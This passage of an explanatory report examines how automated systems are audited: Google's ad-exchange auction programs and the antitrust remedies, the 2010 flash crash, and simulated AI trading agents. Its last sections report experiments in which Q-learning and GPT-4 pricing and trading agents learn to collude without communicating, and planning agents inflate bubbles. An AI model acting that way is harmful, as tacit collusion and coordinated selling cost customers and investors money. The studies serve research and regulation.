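The buyer has the best chance of noticing something in the 90 percent example. A single price of 9 on a bid of 10 is unremarkable, because another buyer may have bid 9. But if the price never falls below 90 percent of the bid in a few hundred wins, coincidence is no longer a believable explanation, as with the two booksellers' fixed ratio. If the exchange instead sets the floor from past bids, the buyer sees that many of its payments are the same amount, but publishers may set floors too, so the buyer cannot tell whose floor it hit.

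The losing buyer, who bid 4, records a loss in every column. The publisher sees its income rise from 3.20 to 7.20 and then fall to 5.04, and unless it knows about the shading program, it may conclude that demand has weakened. An outside exchange facing Poirot would see DV360's bids fall and could suspect shading. It could test this by running honest auctions on part of its traffic and checking whether the bids recovered there. But if DV360 applied one discount to the whole exchange, the honest auctions would get discounted bids too, and the test could not show whether DV360 was shading.

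Bernanke was harder for either the advertiser or the publisher to notice. The first advertiser paid 8, the next-highest bid inside Google Ads, and the publisher received 5, the next-highest bid on AdX from outside Google Ads. Each amount looked like an honest second price to the person who saw it, so only someone who could compare the two would find the difference of 3.

### Testing an auction from outside

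A buyer who doubts an exchange can test it without waiting for suspicious prices. An auction is incentive compatible if no bidder can gain by bidding anything other than its true value, and a buyer can check this by changing its own bids at random. If the buyer earns more on impressions where it bid below its true value than on those where it bid its true value, the auction is not incentive compatible. Lahaie, Muñoz Medina and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, developed such tests in *Testing Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions*.

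The catch is that a floor may depend on old bids. Take an ad worth 10 to the buyer, and let the best rival bid be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The buyer's average gain per auction is then:

| Buyer's bid | Honest second-price auction | Floor at 90% of the current bid | Floor already set at 9 from past bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 4.55 | 2.57 | 0 |
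| 5.50 | 3.99 | 2.76 | 0 |

In the middle column, low bids earn nearly three times as much as honest ones, and the test exposes the exchange immediately. In the last column, a low bid loses. A buyer who lowers a few scattered bids would conclude that honest bidding earns more, even though its own honest bids had raised the floor to 9.

*Testing Dynamic Incentive Compatibility in Display Ad Auctions* (Deng and Lahaie, 2019) describes two experiments that a buyer can run on the same traffic to test whether an exchange is honest. The first tests whether bidding the true value is best in each auction taken alone, and the second tests whether the gain from doing so depends on the buyer's earlier bids. In the example, a buyer who has bid 7 for long enough faces a floor of 6.30. When it goes back to bidding 10, it gains 3.02 per auction on average, compared with 0.95 if it had never lowered its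 bids. An honest auction would give 5.00 either way. The buyer must keep bidding low until the floor responds, and must do so on a part of its traffic for which the exchange sets a separate floor. If the exchange pools all of the buyer's bids, a small experiment will barely move the floor.

These tests protect the person who runs them. On the ad where Google Ads held back the 8, the advertiser had no reason to bid anything but its true value, so its test would find nothing wrong even though the publisher lost 3. A fee that Google adjusts to beat a rival exchange may not harm an honest bidder on AdX either. A failed test shows that bidding honestly costs money, but not which company is responsible or what it intended.

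A holdout experiment compares a random share of auctions exempted from a program with the rest. A publisher can measure what AdX as a whole is worth to it by holding AdX out of some auctions, but only Google could switch off Bernanke while keeping AdX. Even Google's comparison could mislead, because the pool carries money from one auction to another. If money saved in the auctions that use the program also pays for higher bids in the exempt ones, the exempt auctions no longer show what would have happened without the program.

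A cruder test is for a publisher to buy its own ad space. The *Guardian* did this in 2016 and reported that, in the worst case, it received only 30 pence of each pound spent. In 2020 the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accounting firm PwC tried to trace money from 15 advertisers to 12 publishers, but they could match only 31 million of 267 million ad impressions from end to end. On the matched impressions, publishers received about half of the spending, and the accountants could not identify who received another 15 percent. Studies like these can expose high fees, but they are poorly suited to detecting Bernanke or dynamic revenue share, because both programs could change Google's share of individual sales without changing its average share. An investigator would have to measure how much the gap between what advertisers paid and what publishers received varied from ad to ad,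 which requires matched records for a great many ads.

### What compulsory disclosure added

Bernanke became public partly by accident. In April 2021 Google filed a response in the Texas case without properly blacking out the confidential parts. The filing confirmed that the program existed and acknowledged that Google did not tell publishers the details of how it worked. By then the program had been running for more than seven years.

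The lawsuits revealed information that participants could not have learned by bidding. They disclosed the programs' names and dates, which let a publisher compare a fall in its income with a launch. They also revealed which averages Google was holding steady, which explained why totals looked normal, and Google's internal estimates of who would gain. These documents allow a short strategic explanation of AdX's success in many auctions, which is that it saw the rival's price before it had to commit and could adjust its own fee to beat it. The strategy was simple enough for people to understand, but they had lacked the information to identify it.

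Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled on April 17, 2025 that Google had illegally monopolized the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. She rejected a claim about a third market, for advertiser ad networks. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) recounts that the ruling also covered policies that favored Google's own exchange. These included Last Look and First Look, which had let AdX buy space before its rivals could bid, and the Unified Pricing Rules of 2019, which stopped publishers from setting higher price floors for Google than for others. The judge audited Google's conduct against antitrust law using contracts, product rules and internal documents, and did not need to replay individual auctions or decide who should have won them.

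The litigation was a slow and expensive audit, and it depended on the records Google had kept. For years the company let employees' internal chats be deleted automatically after a day. Judge Brinkema wrote that Google's disregard for the rules on preserving evidence might well deserve sanctions, though she did not impose any.

Google defended the programs as ordinary improvements in a competitive business. It said that the data behind Bernanke was comparable to what other buying tools held, that Poirot protected advertisers from exchanges that were not running the auctions they advertised, and that a lower fee on a sale helps a publisher make that sale. Poirot did address a real problem, and in the worked example a buyer recovers 2.70 of the 5 that a hidden floor had cost it. The dynamic revenue share example offers weaker support for Google's defense, since the publisher gained a cent on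 one sale and lost 51 cents on the next. After the 2025 ruling, Google said that it had won half the case and would appeal the other half.

### The remedies in late 2026

The plaintiffs wanted Google to sell AdX and to publish the code DFP uses to make its final choice of ad. PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026) reported that Brinkema's order of September 2, 2026 rejected both requests, along with a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. She concluded that a sale was "neither realistic nor needed," according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law, then let it keep its*. By Montoya's account, she thought that a breakup would be too complex and that AI might disrupt the display ad market anyway, and she criticized the plaintiffs for not having secured a buyer.

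The judge chose to regulate Google's behavior. Google (2025) had argued in its post-trial brief that remedies exist to restore competition, and that its own proposals went further than the liability findings required. The order adopts most of what the two sides had each proposed. Publishers will be able to reach the advertisers on Google Ads without using AdX, and DFP must share real-time auction data with competing exchanges on the same terms as with AdX. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals*, AdX must also send real-time bids to rival ad servers, and the remedy applies worldwide. It lasts six years, but the plaintiffs had asked for fifteen. A court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee it.

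Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, argues in *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* (Rijo, 2026) that the auction data always mattered more than the revenue from display ads. The data helps anyone trying to check an auction, because it lets rivals compare their own bids with what DFP did. Publishing DFP's code would have gone further, since any outsider could then have read the rule it uses to pick a winner, though the code would not have shown what a buying tool had done to its bids beforehand.

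The orders have two gaps that matter for programs like those in the trial. Montoya points out that the orders on data sharing and interoperability leave out DV360, the tool that ran Poirot. The second gap is that Google Ads may still steer bids towards AdX and DFP when advertisers instruct it to do so to meet their return targets, though it may no longer do so otherwise. Many advertisers give an autobidder only a return target, so the monitor may have to judge whether a bid went to AdX because AdX offered the better return. That requires estimating what the same money would have bought elsewhere.

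The US Justice Department praised the decision after the court unsealed it in mid-September, but left open an appeal against the court's refusal to order a sale, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. The European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for favoring its own exchange, and Google responded two months later with proposals that did not include a sale. The Commission holds that only selling part of the business would cure the conflict of interest, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026), written on the day of the American order.

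## The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, the American stock market crashed and largely recovered within an hour. Google's customers could not work out how it ran its auctions because Google kept the records, but regulators investigating the crash could see which account was behind every trade in the contract where the heaviest selling began. Economists have studied those trades ever since and still haven't agreed on one cause of the crash.

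Programs did much of the trading that afternoon, but they mostly followed fixed rules that people had written. Few, if any, were learning systems, so nobody had to interpret a neural network to find out what they were doing.

### Thirty-six minutes

The crash centered on the E-mini, a futures contract that pays according to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. It traded only on an electronic exchange run by CME Group in Chicago. Bad economic news from Europe had made prices swing all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The official report did not name the company, but CNNMoney (2010) noted that press reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas firm.

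The company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however long it took.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts to sell |
| 2:41 | High-frequency firms, which have bought some of the contracts, start selling them on |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These firms trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
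| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, and the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier level |

In the four and a half minutes before the pause, the E-mini lost more than 5 percent. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and about $1 trillion of market value briefly disappeared. Individual stocks kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 stocks and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent above or below those at 2:40.

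High-frequency firms usually hold a contract for a very short time, and they did not want to keep the ones the fund was selling. With few other buyers, they passed many of them back and forth among themselves, which the regulators' staff compared to a game of hot potato. This probably made the fund's program sell faster. Suppose the program sells 1,800 contracts and high-frequency firms pass each of them on five times. That adds 9,000 to the volume, so the program sells another 810 in the next minute, although no new buyer has appeared.

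### The fund's share of the selling

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks, investigated the crash. They released the final version of the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* on September 30, 2010. In their account, the fund's sale hit a market already under strain. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold both the matching shares and SPY, a fund that holds the same 500 stocks. This spread the selling to the stock exchanges. The E-mini ran out of buyers once the high-frequency firms were selling too. Many trading firms' safety checks then stopped their programs, and the remaining orders in some stocks were matched with placeholder quotes as low as a penny.

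Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit." But the fund's sale came first in the staff's account, and the exchange, CME Group (2010), objected to that emphasis. It pointed out that the fund's orders were only 1.3 percent of the 5.7 million E-minis traded that day. In the last three and a half minutes of the fall they were less than 5 percent of sales, and more than half of the fund's selling took place while the price was rising.

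The staff's own figures support that last point, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards. The two sides agree on what the fund did but disagree on how to measure its importance. CME's percentages are a poor measure, because a program set to trade 9 percent of the volume will trade close to 9 percent whether it is harmless or ruinous. It will fall short when trading speeds up, because it bases its orders on the previous minute's volume. Total volume also counts a contract again each time one high-frequency firm sells it to another.

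The fund looks far more important in a comparison of lasting sales with lasting purchases. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses the CFTC's account-level records to identify investors who ended the day having bought or sold on a large scale. Between 2:32 and the pause, the sellers in this group sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The fund alone sold about 35,000 in that time. If it had not sold and everyone else had traded as they did, the group's sales and purchases would have been almost equal.

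Others would probably not have done the same, and the size of the sale cannot fully explain the crash. The regulators' staff found that the same fund had carried out a program of similar size within the previous year, using methods that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on May 6.

### What sixteen accounts did

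Kirilenko and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the high-frequency firms had behaved. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading patterns and chose the high-frequency traders using only data from the three days before the crash, so that their behavior on May 6 could not affect the choice. The sixteen accounts they chose handled about 34 percent of the trading volume on those three days and 29 percent on the day of the crash.

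For every second, the researchers compared changes in the high-frequency traders' holdings with price changes in that second and the 20 before it. These traders tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell, and this pattern did not change significantly during the decline. The market makers, a larger group of slower traders who also buy and sell all day, normally bought as the price fell, but their pattern did change during the decline.

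The records also show a strategic reason for the high-frequency traders' usual success. They were quick to take the last orders at a price that was about to change. They normally made about 34 percent of the sales to other traders' waiting buy orders. Their share rose to 55 percent in the last 100 contracts before the best buying price dropped, then fell to 15 percent at the new price. They traded in much the same way on May 6.

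The high-frequency traders may have contributed to the crash even though their behavior did not change, because trading that is harmless in a busy market can do a lot of damage when few others are trading. Shortly before the pause, the sixteen accounts sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell sharply. In an earlier version of the study, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. In the published version they are more cautious and make no causal claim from the second-by-second comparison, because prices and holdings affect each other. The regulators' staff had based part of their explanation on the first version of this research, so their findings and the study's do not independently confirm each other.

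### When the markets came apart

*The flash crash* by Menkveld and Yueshen (2019) focuses on the arbitrageurs. While they are active, someone selling E-minis in Chicago also indirectly reaches buyers on the stock exchanges. If they stop, the seller can reach only the buyers in the E-mini market. Yueshen explained the findings in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. Just before the crash, the same stock began to trade at different prices on different exchanges, and the stocks where this happened first were also the first to crash. At the widest gap, E-minis were on offer for over 1 percent less than buyers were bidding for SPY. The gap stayed open even though anyone able to buy one contract and sell the matching amount of SPY would have made about $500.

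In this account the fund was a victim, and Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that selling into a cut-off market cost it between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or roughly 2 to 6 percent of the value of the sale. They call their evidence for the breakdown "suggestive," which seems right. The order of events fits, but something else, such as slow data feeds or frightened arbitrageurs, could have both separated the markets and driven prices down. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that some of the busiest accounts outside the high-frequency group kept buying E-minis during the fall, probably as part of arbitrage trades, so the link between the markets may have weakened without breaking.

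### Orders that never traded

In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. His program kept large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. Other traders and their programs could see these orders and might mistake them for real selling pressure. According to the prosecutors, his orders on May 6 were worth up to about $200 million and at times made up more than a fifth of all visible sell orders. He switched the program off a few minutes before the price reached its low.

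The CFTC said that Sarao had contributed to the crash, according to Fox Business' *CME Group Says It May Review Flash Crash Stance After Sarao Arrest*. CME Group (2015) replied that it and the regulators had already concluded that the futures market did not cause the crash, but offered to look at any new information. This was a generous summary of the regulators' findings, since their staff report began its account of the crash with a sale of futures. Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016, but his plea did not establish how his orders had affected the price.

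Kirilenko and colleagues used records of completed trades only, which left out cancelled orders like Sarao's. Fuller records brought him under suspicion, but economists who later examined the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that his spoofing had caused the crash.

### Which accounts can be true together

The records were good for settling disputes about what people did. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the fund could not have been pushing the price down because it had never sent an order that would trade immediately. Menkveld and Yueshen examined the fund's orders and found that half were market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price.

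Most of the remaining disagreement is about what would have happened otherwise. By the but-for test, the fund's sale, the lack of a price limit in its program, the nervous market and the weakened link to the stock exchanges could all be causes of the same crash. Which of them stands out depends on the comparison:

- With no sale at all, the crash looks like the fund's doing.
- With the same sale spread over five hours, the fault lies in a program that ignored the price.
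- With the same fast sale and a working link to the stock exchanges, the arbitrageurs' absence matters most.

The high-frequency traders appear to have been a smaller factor in what happened before 2:45. They and the market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts net. The fund was selling about 2,600 a minute, so even if the two groups had started with none, they would have reached 6,000 in less than two and a half minutes of absorbing its sales. But this calculation leaves out how their trading affected the fund's selling speed. If they had traded less with each other, volume would have been lower and the fund's program would have sold more slowly.

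Sarao's role is the hardest to calculate. Removing his orders would have changed the information every other program received, and no trading record shows how those programs would have responded. Calculating a Shapley value for each party would require the price that every combination of parties would have produced, and nobody has a market model reliable enough to calculate those prices. The CFTC's claim that Sarao contributed is compatible with the staff's original account. CME's claim that the futures market was not the cause contradicts that account, unless "cause" means the only cause.

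### The Treasury market in 2014

On October 15, 2014, something similar happened in the market for US government bonds. Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on ten-year Treasuries fell 0.16 percentage points and came back, without any news that could explain it. Staff from the Treasury, the CFTC, the SEC and the Federal Reserve investigated using records that identified individual participants. The investigators sorted accounts by type of owner, whereas the 2010 researchers had sorted them by trading pattern, as Kirilenko and colleagues mention. The joint report of July 2015 described how each kind of firm had traded during those minutes but identified no single cause.

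The Treasury case makes it harder to blame the failure to agree about 2010 on unusual circumstances, such as a huge sale and a spoofer on the same afternoon. It involved a different market and a different way of grouping the traders, and the investigators again had a detailed replay but no attribution. More complete records can still be worth having, and the audit trail that American regulators built after 2010 has other uses. But a record covers only what happened, so it can't show how the afternoon would have gone under different circumstances.

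### A pause that needed no explanation

The fall in the E-mini ended when the exchange's computer paused trading. The pause may have stopped the fall, though the computer had no information about who was selling or why. CME's safeguard checks for stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a certain level. In a thin market, one such sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. If a chain of them would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, trading pauses for five seconds. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place until the market reopens with an auction.

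The timing strongly suggests that the pause caused the recovery, because the E-mini reached its lowest price just before the pause and began to recover soon after. CME credits the pause with giving traders time to put in new orders. Buyers might have returned without it, however, and a single case is not enough to settle whether they would have. Many individual stocks had no comparable pause that afternoon, and they continued to fall. The halt for the entire market did not apply, because it required a fall of at least 10 percent in the Dow.

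The SEC also acted before it had a full explanation. In June 2010, more than three months before the final staff report, it approved a trial of five-minute pauses for individual stocks that moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The exchanges had already cancelled trades at prices 60 percent or more away from those at 2:40, which they could do by comparing prices, without knowing what caused the crash. But they chose the 60 percent threshold afterwards, so traders could not have known that a purchase at 59 percent below the 2:40 price would stand and one at 61 percent below would be cancelled. CME asked for uniform rules, set in advance, for cancelling trades.

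A pause can also do harm, because it stops people who urgently need to sell from doing so and can interrupt a fall that real bad news justifies. The harm is small if the pause lasts five seconds and much greater if it lasts an hour. But a price limit is also easy to audit, since an outsider needs only the prices and times to check whether the exchange applied it.

### Would AI agents sell together?

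AI agents that run on a few large language models are starting to advise investors and sometimes trade for them. If many agents react to a falling market in the same way, their combined selling could have the same effect as one very large seller, without anyone planning it. Researchers have begun to test this in simulated markets.

Using models from several companies as a precaution did little good in the simulations of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). Two highly capable models from different companies tended to make the same mistakes more often than two weak models from the same company. The paper cites the 2010 crash as an example of what happens when algorithms share similar rules of thumb. Account records better support a different reading of the crash, since they show high-frequency traders and market makers reacting differently to the same fall.

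*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes an experiment closer to the events of May 6. The researchers collected language models' decisions in 36 market situations, nine answers for each, and used them to drive simulated traders. They then ran a large sell program that would lower the price by 2.6 percent on its own. With 200 agents based on a DeepSeek model, which sold once their holdings showed a loss, there was a flash crash in 32 percent of runs. With 300 agents, there was one in 94 percent of runs, although those agents held only about three quarters as many shares as the program was selling. Agents based on Google's Gemini bought some shares as the price fell, and it took 800 of them to cause a crash in 92 percent of runs. A pair of safeguards that included hard limits on the agents prevented these crashes.

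The choice of model therefore mattered a great deal in that experiment. It matters much less for market-wide selling in a larger simulation by Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, an independent researcher who modeled AI agents managing many clients' money. Kohli first asks how many independent opinions such agents really have between them:

N = 1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ)H)]

Here h is the fraction of an agent's view that comes from the individual client, ρ is the fraction of the remainder that all models share, and H measures how concentrated the market for models is. With h = 0.4, ρ = 0.48 and H = 0.66 (the value of H is based on chatbot usage in September 2026), N is about 2, so millions of clients would have only as much variety of opinion as two investors. Splitting the market among countless small providers would reduce H to zero but raise N only to 3.5.

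In Kohli's simulations, market-wide selling came from risk rules added on top of the models rather than from the agents' shared opinions. Agents with the same opinions mostly sold one stock to buy another, which crowded them into the same stocks but took little money out of the market. Under the risk rules, some agents cut their holdings when prices became more volatile, and others halved them after a client had lost 15 percent. Because the agents all watched the same market and traded immediately, they sold together. Splitting the clients among ten equal providers made no measurable difference to the worst five-day falls. Varying the risk rules, spreading trades over five days and capping the agents' share of trading during a rush reduced those falls by 63 percent.

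The two simulations disagree less than they seem to. In the DeepSeek experiment, the language model decided whether to sell when prices were falling, so a different model could decide differently. In Kohli's simulation, a separate rule makes that decision, and the rule stays the same when the model changes. How firms build their products will determine which simulation is the better guide.

Kohli also replayed seven market declines between 1998 and 2022 with agents added that managed 10 percent of the market:

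| Episode | Actual fall | Change with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1998, collapse of the hedge fund LTCM | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | no clear change |

The falls are for an equally weighted index of 20 large American stocks, so they differ from the usual market figures. The agents did the most harm in fast crashes. In 2008 they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point, which left that low slightly higher than it would have been without them. With all three remedies in place, the extra fall in 2020 shrank from 8.6 points to 2.5, and the margin of error included zero.

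These replays have the same weakness as the counterfactuals for 2010, because they assume that everybody else would have traded as they did in reality. The actual prices of 2020 already include the effects of that year's automated selling. The agents also follow simple rules and are not language models, and Kohli had no data on how much real AI agents trade, since such data hardly exist yet. The 2010 crash is not among the seven episodes, and the model could not have reproduced it. The model moves in steps of one day, and by the close on May 6 the Dow was down only about 3 percent. It also reduces all other investors to a formula for how far prices move when the agents trade, so arbitrageurs and high-frequency firms cannot enter or leave the market. Much of the argument about 2010 is over what those traders did.

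## Trading and pricing algorithms that learn not to compete

Programs that set prices or trade against each other can settle into a pattern in which they all gain at the expense of their customers or other investors, whereas in most contests one program's gain is a rival's loss. Human firms usually have to talk to each other to do this, which is illegal. In experiments, learning programs have done it without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate.

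### How a program learns a price

Most of these experiments use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face, called a state, and a column for every action. Each cell estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that state. The program then repeats four steps:

1. It finds the row for the current state.
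2. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes a random one. Random choices are common at first and become rare.
3. It collects its profit and observes the next state.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used.

The update is a weighted average:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate in the next state)

Here α sets how quickly new results replace old ones, and ρ sets how much future profit counts. Nothing in the table describes the rival or the customers. But if the state includes last round's prices, the program can learn to react to what its rival did.

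Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put programs like this in charge of two competing firms. In each round both firms chose one of 15 prices, and simulated customers bought from one of them or from neither. Each program remembered only the previous round's prices. A unit cost 1 to make, and the researchers' demand formula gives these profits per round:

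| | A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Both charge the monopoly price | 1.92 | 1.92 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| A undercuts B | 1.66 | 1.92 | 0.412 | 0.201 |

Undercutting earns A about 0.07 extra for one round. If B responds with a price war that pushes both back to competitive profits, A loses about 0.11 in each round of the war, so even a short war makes the price cut unprofitable.

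In the main experiment, the programs earned about 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. The figure was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. High profits alone could mean that the programs had failed to discover undercutting, so the researchers forced one trained program to cut its price for a single round. Its rival cut its own price in the next round, and both then gradually returned to the old high prices within about five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the price war cost the first program more than it had gained from the cut. Economists call such a response a punishment, although the rival has learned only that a low price is most profitable after a low price.

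### A trading game

Traders on an exchange usually can't see what their rivals did, only how the price moved. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether collusion could still arise. In each round of their simulation, participants trade a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire. Speculators know what it will be worth at the end of the round. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group, which might include small investors who follow price charts, buys whenever the price is below its usual level and sells whenever it is above, regardless of why it moved. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders, but not who placed them.

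In the main version there are two speculators, and the price rises by 1 for every 500 units of net buying. If the asset is worth 1 more than usual, and noise is left out, the possible results are:

| | A buys | B buys | Price rises by | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | 0.67 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| Both hold back, as a cartel would | 125 | 125 | 0.50 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
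| A places a larger order | 187.5 | 125 | 0.625 | 70.3 | 46.9 |

Each speculator's buying raises the price both pay, so they earn more if both hold back. The price then moves only halfway to the asset's true value, instead of two thirds of the way, so anyone who relies on it to judge what the asset is worth is further off.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs and ran the market 1,000 times at each setting. The programs received the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value, but never each other's orders. With very little noise, they earned about 75 percent of the extra profit available to a cartel. A perfect cartel in this game earns only an eighth more than two competitors, so the programs' profit of about 54 each per round was roughly 10 percent more than they would have earned by competing. The investors who ignored the news lost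 about 108. Only about 10 of that was due to the collusion, and they would have lost the rest anyway to competing speculators who knew more than they did.

### Retaliation in a quiet market

When there was little noise, the trading programs learned to retaliate, much as the pricing programs had. Early in training, when both programs traded mostly at random, large orders earned more than small ones. Both therefore placed large orders as random choices became rarer. This worsened the price for both, and their estimates of what large orders would earn fell.

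Eventually, in states where the last price had moved only moderately, the estimate for a large order fell below the estimate for a small one. Both programs switched to small orders in those states, which kept the next price move moderate and led back to the same kind of state. After a big price move, large orders still had the highest estimate in the table, left over from the earlier phase. This sustains the arrangement, because a speculator who places a large order causes a big price move, after which both programs place large orders.

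Dou and colleagues confirmed this by adding an unexpected noise order to a trained market. The programs did not react when the order was 0.25 percent of the size of a speculator's usual order. At 2.5, 11.5 and 15 percent, they traded more aggressively in the next round, by about the same amount each time. Their reaction depended on whether the price had crossed a threshold, and hardly at all on how far. Because they could not distinguish noise from a rival's order, a random trade could lead two speculators to trade aggressively against each other after both had held back.

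The researchers also forced one speculator to place a larger order for one round. That speculator gained and its rival lost, and in the next round both traded aggressively and earned less than usual. Finally, in a very clean but-for test, the researchers retrained the programs without the last price in their state, and the extra profit disappeared.

### A shared mistake in a noisy market

When there is a lot of noise, a speculator can infer little from the last price about what its rival did, so retaliation can't work. The two speculators still earned about 54 each, as before. When the researchers forced one of them to place a larger order, it again gained at its rival's expense, but the rival did not react, and the first speculator returned to its usual order in the next round.

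The extra profit came from an error in learning. When a noise trader happens to buy alongside a speculator, the price rises and reduces the speculator's profit, more so on a larger order. A hypothetical program with α = 0.1 that ignores future rounds always earns 60 from a small order. A large order earns it 65 on average, but luck adds or subtracts 100 each time.

Suppose the program's estimate for large orders is correct, at 65. If the next large order earns −35, the estimate drops to 55. Small orders now look better, so the program switches to them, and its estimate for large orders stays at 55 until it tries one again at random. If the large order earns 165 instead, the estimate rises to 75, and the program keeps placing large orders until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates. In the simulations, random choices were not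 enough to correct this bias when noise was high.

Each program would have earned more by trading aggressively against a cautious rival. But because both made the same mistake, both earned more than if neither had. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity," and the retaliation in quiet markets "artificial intelligence." The shared mistake might not count as collusion under the stricter usage of Calvano and colleagues.

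When few investors ignored the news, the same mistake explained the extra profits at every noise level. In that case, the market maker focuses on inferring the asset's value from the orders. The speculators therefore trade cautiously to avoid revealing it, and the price mostly reflects noise. In one such market the speculators earned only 0.54 each per round, all of it from noise traders.

### The same profits for different reasons

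An investigator who saw only the speculators' profits could not tell which kind of collusion was at work. Experiments can separate them:

| Change | Where programs retaliate | Where programs share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| More noise | Less extra profit | More extra profit |
| Future profits count for more | More extra profit | Almost no effect |
| More speculators | Less extra profit, from four upwards | Less extra profit |
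| One speculator forced to place a larger order | Both trade aggressively in the next round | The rival does not react |

Because noise had opposite effects, extra profits were lowest at intermediate noise levels. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes that middle range as free of collusion, although the original study found some extra profit there too.

Before choosing a remedy, a regulator needs to know whether programs are avoiding competition because they have learned to retaliate or because of a learning bias. Limiting a program's memory makes retaliation harder, but Dou and colleagues warn that it can also make the learning bias worse. Better exploration should reduce the bias, but it also lets programs learn to retaliate in a quiet market.

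The strategic explanation also differs. Another trader could copy retaliation, which economists had described decades before these programs rediscovered it. No one would recommend the shared mistake as a strategy, because a trader who understood it would start placing larger orders.

### Language models and programs that plan

LLM agents already have general knowledge from their training when they start setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a market like Calvano's. In each round the model received the recent prices and profits, along with notes it had written earlier, and chose its next price. Within 300 rounds the agents were charging more than competitive prices, although their instructions contained nothing about colluding.

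Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. One version told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while another pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level under both, but they were higher under the first. The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, and further tests by Fish and colleagues linked this concern to the higher prices. Unlike a Q-table, such notes give investigators written reasons to examine, though these reasons may not match what drives the model's choices.

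Identical agents collude more easily than real firms would. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that language models were less able to keep prices high when they differed in how much they valued future profits or in what data they could see. Adding competitors also weakened the collusion.

The Wharton group has since studied programs that plan. The programs in its first study reacted to past results, while a planning program also predicts how its own trades will change the situations it faces later. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a simulated market in which some investors buy because the price has been rising. Speculators can exploit these investors by buying together after good news, pushing the price above what the asset is worth, and then selling.

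This is harder to sustain than holding back. Once the price is far too high, each speculator has an incentive to sell before the others, and if no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a speculator who sold early. The planning programs still learned to do it, again without communicating, when enough investors were following the trend. According to Goldstein, the simpler programs did not. The harm also differs, since the planning programs made prices more volatile, whereas the first study's programs made them less informative.

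### How likely this is in a real market

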